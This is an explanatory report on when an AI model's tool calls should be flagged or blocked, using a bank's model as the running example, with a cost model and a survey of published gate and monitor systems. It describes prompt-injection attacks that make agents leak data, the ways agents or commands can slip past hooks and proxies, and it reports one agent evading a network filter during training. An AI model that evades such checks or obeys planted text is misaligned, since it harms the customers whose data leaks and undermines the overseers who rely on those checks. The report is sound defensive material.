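- **Soft-block.** The software blocks the call and returns an error, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

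The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
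| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two that got worse, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest baseline scores and so had less to gain. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models according to Elkoussy and Perez's scores, though they write that it was four. Averaged over all seven models, compliance was 0.76 at baseline, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block.

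Elkoussy and Perez report that models rarely insisted on a blocked call and usually responded to the warning by doing something different. Block-and-warn led to more tool calls because it kept models working when they would otherwise have stopped too early. Soft-block shortened runs by ending them before the model could recover. On two of the hardest kinds of task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer about 37% of the time at baseline, 40% with block-and-warn and 17% with soft-block.

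Block-and-warn raised compliance by 9 points but accuracy by only 1.9 points on average. The software used the same rules to block calls and to score compliance, so some of the compliance gain follows automatically from the blocking. The tools did simple arithmetic, and nobody attacked the agents.

The repeat rule also makes block-and-warn unsuitable for stopping a theft, because the model can approve its own blocked request by repeating it. If planted text persuaded the bank's assistant to try to send the same email twice in a row, the second one would go out. Soft-block has no such exception, but it ends the run, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction may leave the records inconsistent.

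### Gates that raise task success

A block can also prevent an agent from ruining its own work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on simulated airline customer service from the benchmark τ²-bench. The airline's written policy forbids some cancellations, but the cancellation tool accepts any properly formed request. An agent can therefore cancel a booking it shouldn't, receive no error and tell the customer that everything went well. With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, 78% of failed runs ended with wrong records but no error from a tool.

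Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic gates that read the airline's records before the agent changes them. The gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, the baggage, the number of passengers and whether the agent has read the record first. When a gate blocks a call, it returns a reason to the model, and the agent can continue.

The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each group. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with new random seeds and 750 runs in each group, the share rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of completing the same task five times out of five rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

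Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. For each combination of model and settings that Reddy and colleagues tried with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, runs with gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, and runs without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gates made this difference because they check the airline's records instead of relying on what the customer says.

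GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated the test. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, which shows that this stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct according to the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. Their removal test, run on these four gates plus a fifth candidate, supports this less clearly, because success fell by only 2 points without the cancellation gate. Removing any one of the other three raised success by 3 or 4 points, so some of them may have done more harm than good.

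A deterministic block also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In one task, the gate kept giving the agent the same rejection, and the agent failed all five times. Part of the overall gain may come from the explanation the model receives, and Reddy and colleagues didn't test a block without one. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so results from new seeds don't show how well the gates would work on new tasks.

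The benefit of gates also depends on the tools. In simulated retail work, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, successes fell from 40 of 64 without gates to 37 of 64 with them. The drop could be due to chance, but a mistake in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

### Prevention, deterrence and usefulness together

The evidence is strongest for prevention, because a call that never runs has no effect, whatever the model does next. How much blocking helps depends on what the check recognises and whether the same harm can happen another way. The 31-point drop in GLM-4.7's leaks and the 37.5-point drop in Wang's pooled attacks measure different harms under different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show which blocking method works better.

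None of the four studies shows deterrence. The GAP score is fixed at the first attempt, and Wang's switch ends the run before a model can react. In the other two studies, the models that changed course were correcting a call after a rejection. An agent without memory between runs starts the next run with no record of that rejection. The bank should therefore expect forbidden attempts to continue at about the same rate, and an outage of its gate would immediately expose the bank to them.

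An agent's usefulness seems to depend most on what happens after a block. Agents did better on average when they received a warning or a reason and could continue. Ending the run after repeated violations removed the benefit for most models. Hempel and colleagues' system, which also tells the agent to continue with the user's task, completed more tasks under attack than an unprotected agent did. But Elkoussy and Perez's study included no attackers, and Reddy and colleagues mostly tested ordinary customer requests. None of the four studies measured whether the warnings would also help an attacker, as detailed refusals can.

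## Choosing between flagging and blocking

The bank can choose between flagging and blocking by comparing their average costs, which depend on five quantities:

- p, the probability that the item is a violation
- H, the harm if a violation takes effect and nobody undoes any of it
- C, the cost of blocking a harmless item
- c, the cost of reviewing one flagged item
- r, the share of the harm that a review can still undo

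### The decision rule

If the bank allows every item of this kind, it suffers H whenever one is a violation, which averages pH. If it flags them, it always pays for the review, and a violation still does whatever harm the review can't undo. If it blocks them, it pays C whenever an item was harmless. The average costs are:

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | pH |
| Flag | c + p(1 − r)H |
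| Block | (1 − p)C |

Flagging is cheaper than allowing when

p > c / (rH),

and blocking is cheaper than flagging when

p > (C − c) / (C + (1 − r)H).

If r is so low that flagging is never the cheapest response, the bank only has to compare blocking with allowing. Blocking is cheaper when p > C / (C + H).

Suppose a violation does €10,000 of harm, a wrong block costs €20 and a review costs €5. These invented values are the same for all three actions in the table, so only r changes.

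| Action | r | Flag above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email, which nobody can recall | 0 | Never | 0.2% |
| Making a payment, where a review can undo half the harm | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Saving a letter that the bank can nearly always withdraw in time | 0.99 | 0.05% | 12.5% |

For the payment, flagging is the best response only when the probability of a violation is between 0.1% and 0.3%. For the letter, the bank should flag until that probability reaches 12.5%. Blocking thresholds as low as 0.2% follow from a harm 500 times as large as that of a wrong block.

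Flagging is the cheapest response for some items only if

r > c/C + c/H,

which is about 25% with these values. A review that costs a quarter as much as a wrong block therefore has to undo at least a quarter of the harm.

The bank could easily overestimate r by considering only the recovery rate, because r depends on every step after the flag. If reviewers open 80% of alerts in time, recognise 90% of the violations they open, and can recover 70% of the money, r is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

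Holding the email works better than flagging it, because the reviewer reads it before it is sent. If the delay costs another €3 and reviewers recognise 90% of violations, a hold costs 8 + 0.1pH euros on average. Holding is cheaper than allowing the email when p is above 0.09%, and blocking is cheaper than holding only when p is above 1.2%.

The rule requires p to be an actual probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Shire and Kim's detector, for example, was overconfident. The bank can estimate p by having people label a sample of items from each score range and finding the fraction that are violations.

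### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as fixed. Blocking would be worth more than the formula gives if it made people or models attempt fewer violations. None of the four experiments described earlier showed such deterrence in models, but a person who remembers a block may behave differently.

The information from flagging also has some value. If each review improves the classifier by €2 on average, the net cost of a review falls from €5 to €3. At r = 0.5, the flagging threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.06% and the blocking threshold rises from 0.30% to 0.34%, which is a small change.

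Losing customers can matter more. If each wrong block has a 1% chance of losing a customer worth €3,000, C rises from €20 to €50, and the blocking threshold at r = 0.5 triples to 0.9%. The cost may also rise each time the same customer is wrongly blocked, so the bank should look at repeated blocks separately from the average.

Once attackers learn which wording the classifier misses, more of the low-scoring items are violations, so the bank's old estimates of p are too low. Attackers can also try again after a block. Suppose 5% of blocked violations succeed on a later attempt, whereas a review ends with the bank suspending the account. Flagging is then cheaper than blocking at every value of p when r = 0.99. The bank can also both block and review an item, which costs more per item but stops the first attempt and any later ones.

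### Base rates and review load

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the retrieval classifier described earlier. Suppose an assistant handles one million exchanges a day, 100 of them are violations, and its classifier catches 95. The table treats two figures from Anthropic's research, 0.05% and 0.38%, as false-positive rates.

| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
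|---|---|---|
| Violations caught per day | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms per day | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 16% | 2.4% |
| Review time per day, at three minutes an alarm | 30 hours | 195 hours |
| Review time per violation found | 19 minutes | 2 hours |
| Daily cost of flagging, with r = 0.99 | €12,500 | €29,000 |
| Daily cost of blocking | €10,000 | €76,000 |

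The last two rows use the same invented costs as before and leave out the five missed violations, which do the same harm in either mode. For an item that has raised an alarm, p equals the classifier's precision, so the decision rule gives the same answer as the table. At r = 0.99, the bank should block if precision is above 12.5%, so it should block with the better classifier and flag with the worse one. At r = 0.5, it should block with either.

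If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts, the better classifier needs five reviewers and the worse one needs 33, who would find no more violations than the five.

A long queue may also make the reviews worse. At 2.4% precision, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 97.6% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a useless measure of the reviewer's work. If reviewers under this load recognise only half of the violations, r falls from 0.99 to about 0.5 and the blocking threshold falls from 12.5% to 0.3%. The bank would have chosen flagging because so many alarms were false, but the load from those alarms would have pushed the threshold below 2.4% and made blocking the better choice.

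Kaptein and colleagues' warning about overloaded reviewers is plausible, but none of the experiments described earlier measured people working through a long queue. The bank can measure how well its own reviewers do this by planting known violations among the alerts. If reviewers recognise 70 of 100 planted violations, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The planted cases should be as hard to spot as real ones, and they should arrive at busy times too.

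The other way to protect reviewers is to send them fewer cases. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) proposes a system with four levels of review. At the "auto" and "spot check" levels, a decision goes through without waiting for anyone. At the "gate" and "hold" levels, the system suspends the decision until a person acts. The software fixes the level for the rest of the case, so a later step can't lower it.

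Seck tested this on 11 appeals against health insurers that had refused to approve a treatment. No wrong decision took effect without review, while two standard ways of prompting a model produced five and six wrong decisions. The sample is tiny, and the paper reports 10 of 11 cases correct but describes two errors. A system could also avoid unreviewed errors by sending every case to a person, so the bank should measure how many correct decisions each level delays.

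### From shadow mode to blocking

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system with separate shadow and blocking modes. Maat uses fixed rules, with no language model, to check the data that one AI agent passes to the next against a written record of what the workflow allows. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%, and Maat stops the data before the next agent writes the invoice.

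In "warn" mode, Maat records such a finding and lets the work continue. In "intervene" mode, a serious finding stops the work or sends it to a recovery step. Elina recommends starting a new set of rules in warn mode, so a company can see what the rules would have blocked while it corrects them.

Elina's own experiment shows why this is sensible. It simulated six workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with faults planted in the data. There were 174 runs in each of three modes (off, warn and intervene). The paper's original version reported that intervening improved results in all six, but a later audit found that three of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a success.

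Elina then read all 94 halts from intervene mode. Maat had stopped a planted fault in 45 of them and a real, unplanted fault in 13. One was a legitimate request for human help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms, including 17 of the 22 halts in hospital triage. When Elina counted every halt without a verified cause as failed work, intervening did worse than no check in four of the six workflows, by as much as 61%.

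A corrected comparison kept only runs that finished or stopped for a verified fault. In those runs, intervening raised scores by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and by 0.8% in software development. But this comparison favours Maat because it excludes false alarms, and it kept only 9 of the 25 hospital runs. Elina works for the company that makes Maat, so the false alarms are more convincing evidence than the gains.

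Every false alarm came from a fault in the checks, and none from the model:

- In 22 cases, Maat carried over a record of earlier failures and switched to its strictest checks. These required evidence of where each value came from but looked for it in only one place.
- In 8, it treated a correct empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing information.
- In 4, it compared a correctly refused insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one.
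- In 1, it read a count of transactions as a tax rate.

People reading the alerts in a warn-mode trial could have found these faults. Reading 94 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 16 hours. The planted faults also made the experiment's results look better than they would in live use. If clean runs produced false alarms at the rate of 35 in 174, 1,000 clean runs would produce about 200 needless halts, and there would be few real faults to catch.

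Warn mode lets harmful actions continue. In the online retail workflow, an agent repeatedly counted revenue twice, but Maat classed this as only a warning, so the work continued with the wrong figures. In the example of a million exchanges, a shadow trial at r = 0.5 would let through 95 detected violations a day, causing €475,000 of harm daily. For actions like these, the bank should first run the check on stored traffic. Elina tested the corrected rules this way, by replaying the saved outputs of every run, but hasn't yet reported a new live test.

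Before switching to blocking, the bank should measure several things:

- **Precision.** If 32 of 200 labelled alarms are real violations, precision is 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%. That doesn't settle whether it exceeds the 12.5% threshold. The same share among 1,000 alarms gives 14% to 18%, which does. The bank should also measure each language and each route separately.
- **Missed violations.** The alarms reveal nothing about these, and sampling the rest of the traffic hardly helps. With five missed violations in a million exchanges, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one only about 5% of the time. The bank needs test attacks instead.
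- **Interrupted tasks.** One task can raise five alarms in shadow mode but would stop at the first in blocking mode. The bank should therefore count tasks with at least one alarm that would have blocked.
- **Delay and failures.** A slow check may go unnoticed while nothing waits for its verdict.

Elina lists five reasons a check may raise no alarms in shadow mode. The test may never have produced the violation, an earlier check may have stopped it, the agent may have corrected it, the rule may have read the wrong field, or the data may have been fine. Only in the last case did the rule correctly find nothing.

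Lower running costs are also a misleading sign, because stopping correct work saves money on the steps that follow. Elina's first version reported that Maat cut model costs by 49% in hospital triage, but the saving fell to 21% after the audit.

The bank can then start by blocking only the highest-scoring items on one route and extend the block if precision and complaints remain acceptable. It should decide in advance what would make it return to flagging. It should also run another shadow trial for any changed rule or new data format, because Elina's false alarms came from the rules and settings as much as from the software that ran them.

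### Appeals and explanations

Even a well-tested block will stop some harmless emails. An appeal can undo part of the harm, much as a review can undo part of the harm from a flagged violation. Suppose half of the wrongly blocked customers appeal successfully, which reduces the cost of each of those mistakes from €20 to €8, including the reviewer's time. The average cost of a wrong block falls to €14, and the blocking threshold at r = 0.5 falls from 0.30% to 0.18%. A bank with a quick appeals process can therefore justify blocking more emails.

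The number of appeals is a poor measure of wrong blocks, because many customers will give up or phone a branch instead. If wrong blocks affect 500 people a day and 10% of them appeal, the bank gets only 50 appeals. The bank still needs to label a random sample of blocked items to estimate how many blocks are wrong.

Using a language model to decide appeals is risky. In Seck's test on insurance appeals, the models under standard prompting tended to overturn the insurer's refusal whether or not the case met the criteria. If a model at the bank did the same, an attacker could get a blocked email released just by appealing. A person should decide appeals instead, preferably someone who didn't approve the original rule. The release should cover only that email, for the same reason Jing's approvals work only once.

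When the assistant blocks the email to the accountant, the customer needs to know that it wasn't sent, why in general terms, what she can do next and how to appeal. "We haven't sent this email because you haven't confirmed the address" is more useful than "Your request violates our policy" because it gives her a way to fix the problem. If she appeals, a reference number lets the reviewer find the exact decision.

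The reviewer needs more detail than the customer, including the blocked text, the version of the rule, and the facts or score behind the verdict. Seck argues that an explanation should be recorded during the decision, not summarized afterwards. This matters most for a classifier, because if the bank later asks a language model why the classifier blocked an email, the answer may be plausible but unrelated to the actual cause.

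Fixed rules are easier to explain and correct than classifiers. Maat's finding about the discount includes the broken rule, and anyone can check it by comparing 40% with 10%. Of Maat's 35 false alarms, 22 had the same cause, so a single correction could remove them. A bank can explain a classifier's block only in broad terms, such as "this looked like a request for someone else's data", and changing the threshold to release one email affects many others.

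### What EU law requires

Some of these choices are not up to the bank, because the EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Papers written before July 2026 give earlier, outdated dates.

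A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Annex III includes assessing creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It probably covers an assistant that assesses loan applicants, but not one that explains card charges. If the bank's assistant is covered, the bank would have three duties that affect its choice between flagging and blocking.

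The first duty requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the company that uses it monitor its operation. Flagging and blocking can both produce such logs, so this duty gives no reason to choose one over the other.

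Human oversight requires more than a log. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and stop it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An agent that stops halfway through a transaction may not be in a safe state, so the bank has to plan how to handle unfinished work.

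Springlex's copy of the Act, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that gave two reviewers 195 hours of alerts to review each day would struggle to show that they had enough support.

Seck distinguishes between systems that let people override a decision and systems that do nothing until a person agrees. These provisions of the Act mostly require only the ability to override. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which in effect requires a hold. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

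Under the same July 2026 regulation, the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. A filter that only flags a finished image can't meet that standard by itself, because the image already exists. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

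The European Union's regulation doesn't require a block at any particular point. Its introductory notes list possible measures, including removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a single failure doesn't automatically make a system illegal. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so they also need flags to find cases their preventive measures missed.

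## Enforcement designs compared by where the check sits

Suppose the bank has settled on a rule that the assistant may email account data only to addresses the customer has confirmed. It can put this rule in six places:

- in the instructions that the model reads
- in code inside the assistant's own process (the running program)
- in a hook, a point where the agent framework (ready-made software that connects a model to its tools) calls a check before each tool call
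- in a gateway or proxy that relays traffic between the assistant and the model
- at the boundary of the operating system or network, where files change and data leaves
- in an outside program that reads the logs

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | Responses | Who could alter it | Paths that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Everything the model reads | Whatever the model does: refuse, ask or carry on | The bank, and in effect anyone whose text reaches the model | Any action, if the model doesn't comply |
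| Code inside the process | Arguments, conversation and program state | Block, modify, hold, flag | Developers, and any code that runs in the same process | Functions and libraries without the check |
| Framework hook | Each proposed tool call and its session | Block, modify, hold, flag | Anyone who can edit the agent's settings, perhaps including the agent | Actions outside the framework's tools |
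| Gateway or proxy | Text and tool calls that pass between agent and model | Block, modify, hold, reroute, flag | The proxy's administrators, and whoever sets the address the agent calls | Commands that run locally, and direct connections |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs, destinations and unencrypted content | Block, hold, flag | The machine's administrators, and an attacker who escapes the sandbox | Harm done through permitted actions |
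| Outside observer | Whatever the logs contain | Flag, or refuse later tasks | Whoever writes or stores the logs | Anything nobody logged |

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is easy to add and can apply to cases that no rule's author foresaw, but it can't stop anything by itself. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent that could read classified files and send email, and that had been instructed not to leak data. Planted text in a document got the agent to send top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials. When their enforcement system, FORGE, checked the same model's actions, no data leaked in five trials with each of three configurations. By the earlier formula, no successful attacks in five attempts is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45%, so their larger tests are better evidence.

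Prompting can still reduce the number of attacks that later checks have to stop. In one of those larger tests, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results lowered the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.0% to 83.7%. The bank could add a prompt like this, but it would still need a real check.

### Rules inside the agent's software

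AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has a simple form for checks on an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. The bank's rule could look like this:

- **Trigger:** the assistant is about to call the email function.
- **Predicate:** the recipient is not a confirmed address.
- **Enforcement:** hold the email and ask the customer.

This works well for checking the address, which is a named field in the call. It works less well for checking whether the email draws on the hotel's invoice through a summary. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes AgentSpec among the systems that evaluate each call in isolation and so can't follow data through several steps. Palumbo and colleagues' comparison also lists AgentSpec as not supporting tracing of which earlier events influenced an action. Both groups built competing systems, and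 they compare AgentSpec's features rather than its results.

FORGE adds that history. Its rules are in Datalog, as described earlier, and code woven into the agent's process supplies the facts. For an email, it works as follows:

1. As the assistant runs, FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph. It draws an arrow to each event from the earlier events that may have influenced it.
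2. When the assistant calls the email function, FORGE suspends the call.
3. It gathers facts about the call, the user's verified identity and the part of the graph that leads to this email. If some of those events haven't reached the policy engine yet, it waits for them.
4. The policy engine works out everything that follows from the facts and the rules. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the email. If only a permission follows, it lets the email go, and if neither follows, it applies a default that the bank has chosen.
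5. After a denial, the model receives feedback and can try something else.

The graph is more precise than a chronological log. Suppose one agent reads the hotel's invoice while another emails a different customer. The invoice comes first in the log, but the graph has no arrow from it to the email, so the invoice isn't a reason to block the email. The check can block a harmless action if the graph has an unnecessary arrow, or miss a leak if the graph lacks a necessary one.

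Palumbo and colleagues' largest security test used AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted-text attacks mentioned earlier, with a GPT-4o agent. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each configuration. All the configurations in this table also repeated the user's request:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
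| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict rules block any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The provenance rules check whether the user requested the effect and where the action's target came from. They nearly doubled the number of completed tasks at about the same level of security, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE. A simple list of permitted tools kept more of the agent's usefulness but let through about three times as many attacks.

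The results were better where the rules described a business procedure. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one of the three did slightly worse. In simulated retail work, success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, which could be chance. Reddy and colleagues' gates also helped in the airline tasks but not the retail ones. In a drug-safety system with several agents, 40 unauthorised database queries occurred over 15 trials without FORGE. None occurred with it, and every answer was still correct.

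The check's median delay was below one millisecond in the airline tests, but the whole task can take longer because a blocked agent often does more work. The mean run time rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds in the AgentDojo test and from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds in the drug-safety system.

FORGE's guarantee covers only the functions and libraries it has been connected to. Palumbo and colleagues state that code that communicates through another channel escapes the check. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE also didn't check the agent's final written answer, which is where most of the remaining attacks succeeded.

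### A hook that the agent could remove

A hook usually runs as a separate small program, but the agent's own settings determine whether it runs. OATS, the system described in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), uses a hook to sort each command into one of 33 classes, such as reading credentials or deleting files, and decide whether this agent may perform that class of action unattended. The paper is unusually clear that an agent that can run commands on the same machine could edit the settings that install the hook, or use a tool that the hook doesn't cover.

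OATS protects its records by including in each entry a digest of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the operator holds, so later edits can be detected. But a valid record doesn't prove that the hook was running the whole time. To protect the hook as well, the bank would have to keep the hook's settings and program where the agent has no permission to write.

Taneja and Weber tested OATS on a live agent that followed 53 published "skills", or packages of instructions. A public registry had cleared all 53, although each described an action that OATS never permits without approval. The agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and OATS stopped it every time. The median delay was 67.6 milliseconds per tool call, nearly all of it spent starting the hook program.

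Those agents weren't trying to evade the hook. When Taneja and Weber rewrote forbidden commands in 59 equivalent ways, OATS recognised 75% of them, or 52% if each of the eight rewriting techniques counts equally. It recognised every command that was simply wrapped inside another, but none of the actions spread over several commands, because it evaluates each command without considering earlier ones. Taneja and Weber work for the company that publishes OATS, but they released the test so that others can use it on competing systems.

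### A proxy between the agent and the model

A proxy can add checks without any change to the agent's code. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) demonstrates this with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for programmable checks on conversations, and an agent that uses the LangGraph framework and runs on Red Hat's AI platform. The example is a banking agent, similar to the bank's assistant, that without guardrails might explain how to commit cheque fraud, respond to profanity or help a customer bake a chocolate cake.

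The bank's assistant would send its model requests to the proxy's address. The proxy would check each request and either return a refusal or forward it to the model. It can check the model's response in the same way before the assistant receives it. Each request contains the whole conversation, so the proxy can judge whether a question is about fraud or cake, which a check on files and network addresses can't do.

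Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested a different proxy, AgentWarden, which focuses on tool calls. It reads each response from the model and replaces forbidden calls with a notice. Fixed rules check the calls first, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. If they find nothing, a small language model takes about 800 milliseconds to evaluate the calls, except those to a few tools considered safe. A separate component shows the agent only the tools that suit its task.

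In 500 automated tasks, the proxy blocked 26.2% of 447 tool calls. A fixed rule forbids shell commands, so the proxy blocked all 70 attempts to run them. Of the 100 hostile tasks, the proxy blocked 38, the model refused another 54, and the remaining 8 led to no dangerous call. More of the reported 92% coverage therefore comes from the model than from the proxy. The small language model also blocked about 22 harmless requests to write files.

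AgentWarden hardly helped against planted text. On AgentDojo it lowered the attack success rate from 90.3% to 88.9%, and in the simulated bank it made no difference, with the rate staying at 92.4%. Its average delay was 340 milliseconds per tool call. Sidik and Rokach attribute the small effect to AgentWarden checking tool calls, whereas planted text arrives in tool results. That can't be the whole explanation, since FORGE also checks actions and stopped most attacks on the same benchmark. A likelier reason is that these attacks often misuse an ordinary function, such as one that sends a payment, and only the call's history shows that the user never asked for it.

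Sidik and Rokach also found two kinds of traffic that the proxy missed. In one test, a model wrote dangerous instructions in its reply without calling any tool, so a check on tool calls had nothing to block. They have since added a text classifier, which is off by default. It labeled all seven sample replies correctly but takes about a second per reply.

The other gap was a route around the proxy. DeepAgents, another agent framework, has a setting that lets a local backend run commands directly on the host machine. In Sidik and Rokach's test, a command run this way returned real files from the host. The proxy was working correctly and its rules would have forbidden the command, but no tool call ever reached it. They recommend turning off local execution and adding a sandbox. One test cannot show how common such routes are, but it does show that a proxy in front of the model does not check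 everything the agent does. The coverage tests described earlier would find this gap only if the bank's inventory included the local backend.

### The operating system and the network

Suppose the bank lets its assistant write and run short scripts, for instance to add up a customer's payments. A check on the tool call may not be able to tell what such a script will do. Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built at Google with two universities, runs the script first and decides afterwards whether its effects become real:

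1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files, so any changes stay in that layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks what the command has done so far before it forwards or drops the request.
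4. Tether translates the system calls into a sequence of 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
5. A separate monitor compares those actions with the policy. If it permits them all, Tether applies the file changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The monitor gives every file a label, such as Public or Sensitive. When a script copies a file, the copy's label becomes

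σ(copy) = σ(original) ⊔ σ(folder),

where σ is the label and ⊔ picks the stricter of two levels. The agent's context also has a label, T, which starts at the lowest level. When the agent reads a file r, the label becomes T ⊔ σ(r), so the context is at least as sensitive as anything the agent has read. A simple rule could then permit the upload of a file f only when T ⊔ σ(f) is Public.

Suppose the bank labels "payments" as Sensitive and "summary" as Public, and the assistant runs three commands. It uploads the summary to the accountant's website, copies the payments into the summary, and uploads the summary again. The monitor permits the first upload and the copy, but the copy changes the summary's label to Sensitive. The monitor therefore denies the second upload, although the command is identical to the first. The result would be the same if the data passed through several temporary files.

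NVIDIA's OpenShell also works at this level, but with fixed lists. According to Sistla and colleagues, it combines file restrictions, enforced by the operating system's kernel, with rules about which network destinations an agent may reach. Such lists don't record earlier copies, so a list that permits the accountant's website would permit both uploads. But they are much simpler than Tether's labels and may be enough for an assistant that needs to contact only a few addresses.

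Sistla and colleagues wrote their monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of their test policy, for example that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover sequences of permitted actions of any length, but not the translation from system calls to actions, where a missed copy would leave a file with the wrong label. To find such errors, the team generated random chains of file operations and had a language model attack the system in ten tasks. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed what it found.

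The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, some with a hidden hostile task. Tether stopped all 344 hostile runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Fifty of those false positives were unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 were requests to undeclared websites. The other 17 came from commands such as a search of every folder, which opens secret files. Tether has to treat those files as read, even if the agent makes no use of them.

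By the earlier formula, finding no misses in 344 attempts puts the miss rate below about 0.9%, but only for similar runs. The test covered only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can interpret. The team also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on new ones. And because the runs were recordings, the agents couldn't respond to a block by finding another route or by finishing the task in a permitted way.

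Tether's tracing also slowed the experiments considerably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster method. Tether currently decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated websites in the tests. With a real website, the monitor could still act on the destination and on which files the script had read, but not on the encrypted content.

A boundary also has to cover every kind of network traffic. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on domain-name lookups and queried an outside chatbot.

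### Meaning near the model, coverage near the effect

An email can follow every rule about files and addresses and still do harm. Suppose the assistant tells the customer's accountant that the bank has refunded the hotel charge when it hasn't. The address is correct and the customer has agreed to share the data, so a check at the network boundary would let the message through. A classifier that reads both the conversation and the payment records might catch the mistake.

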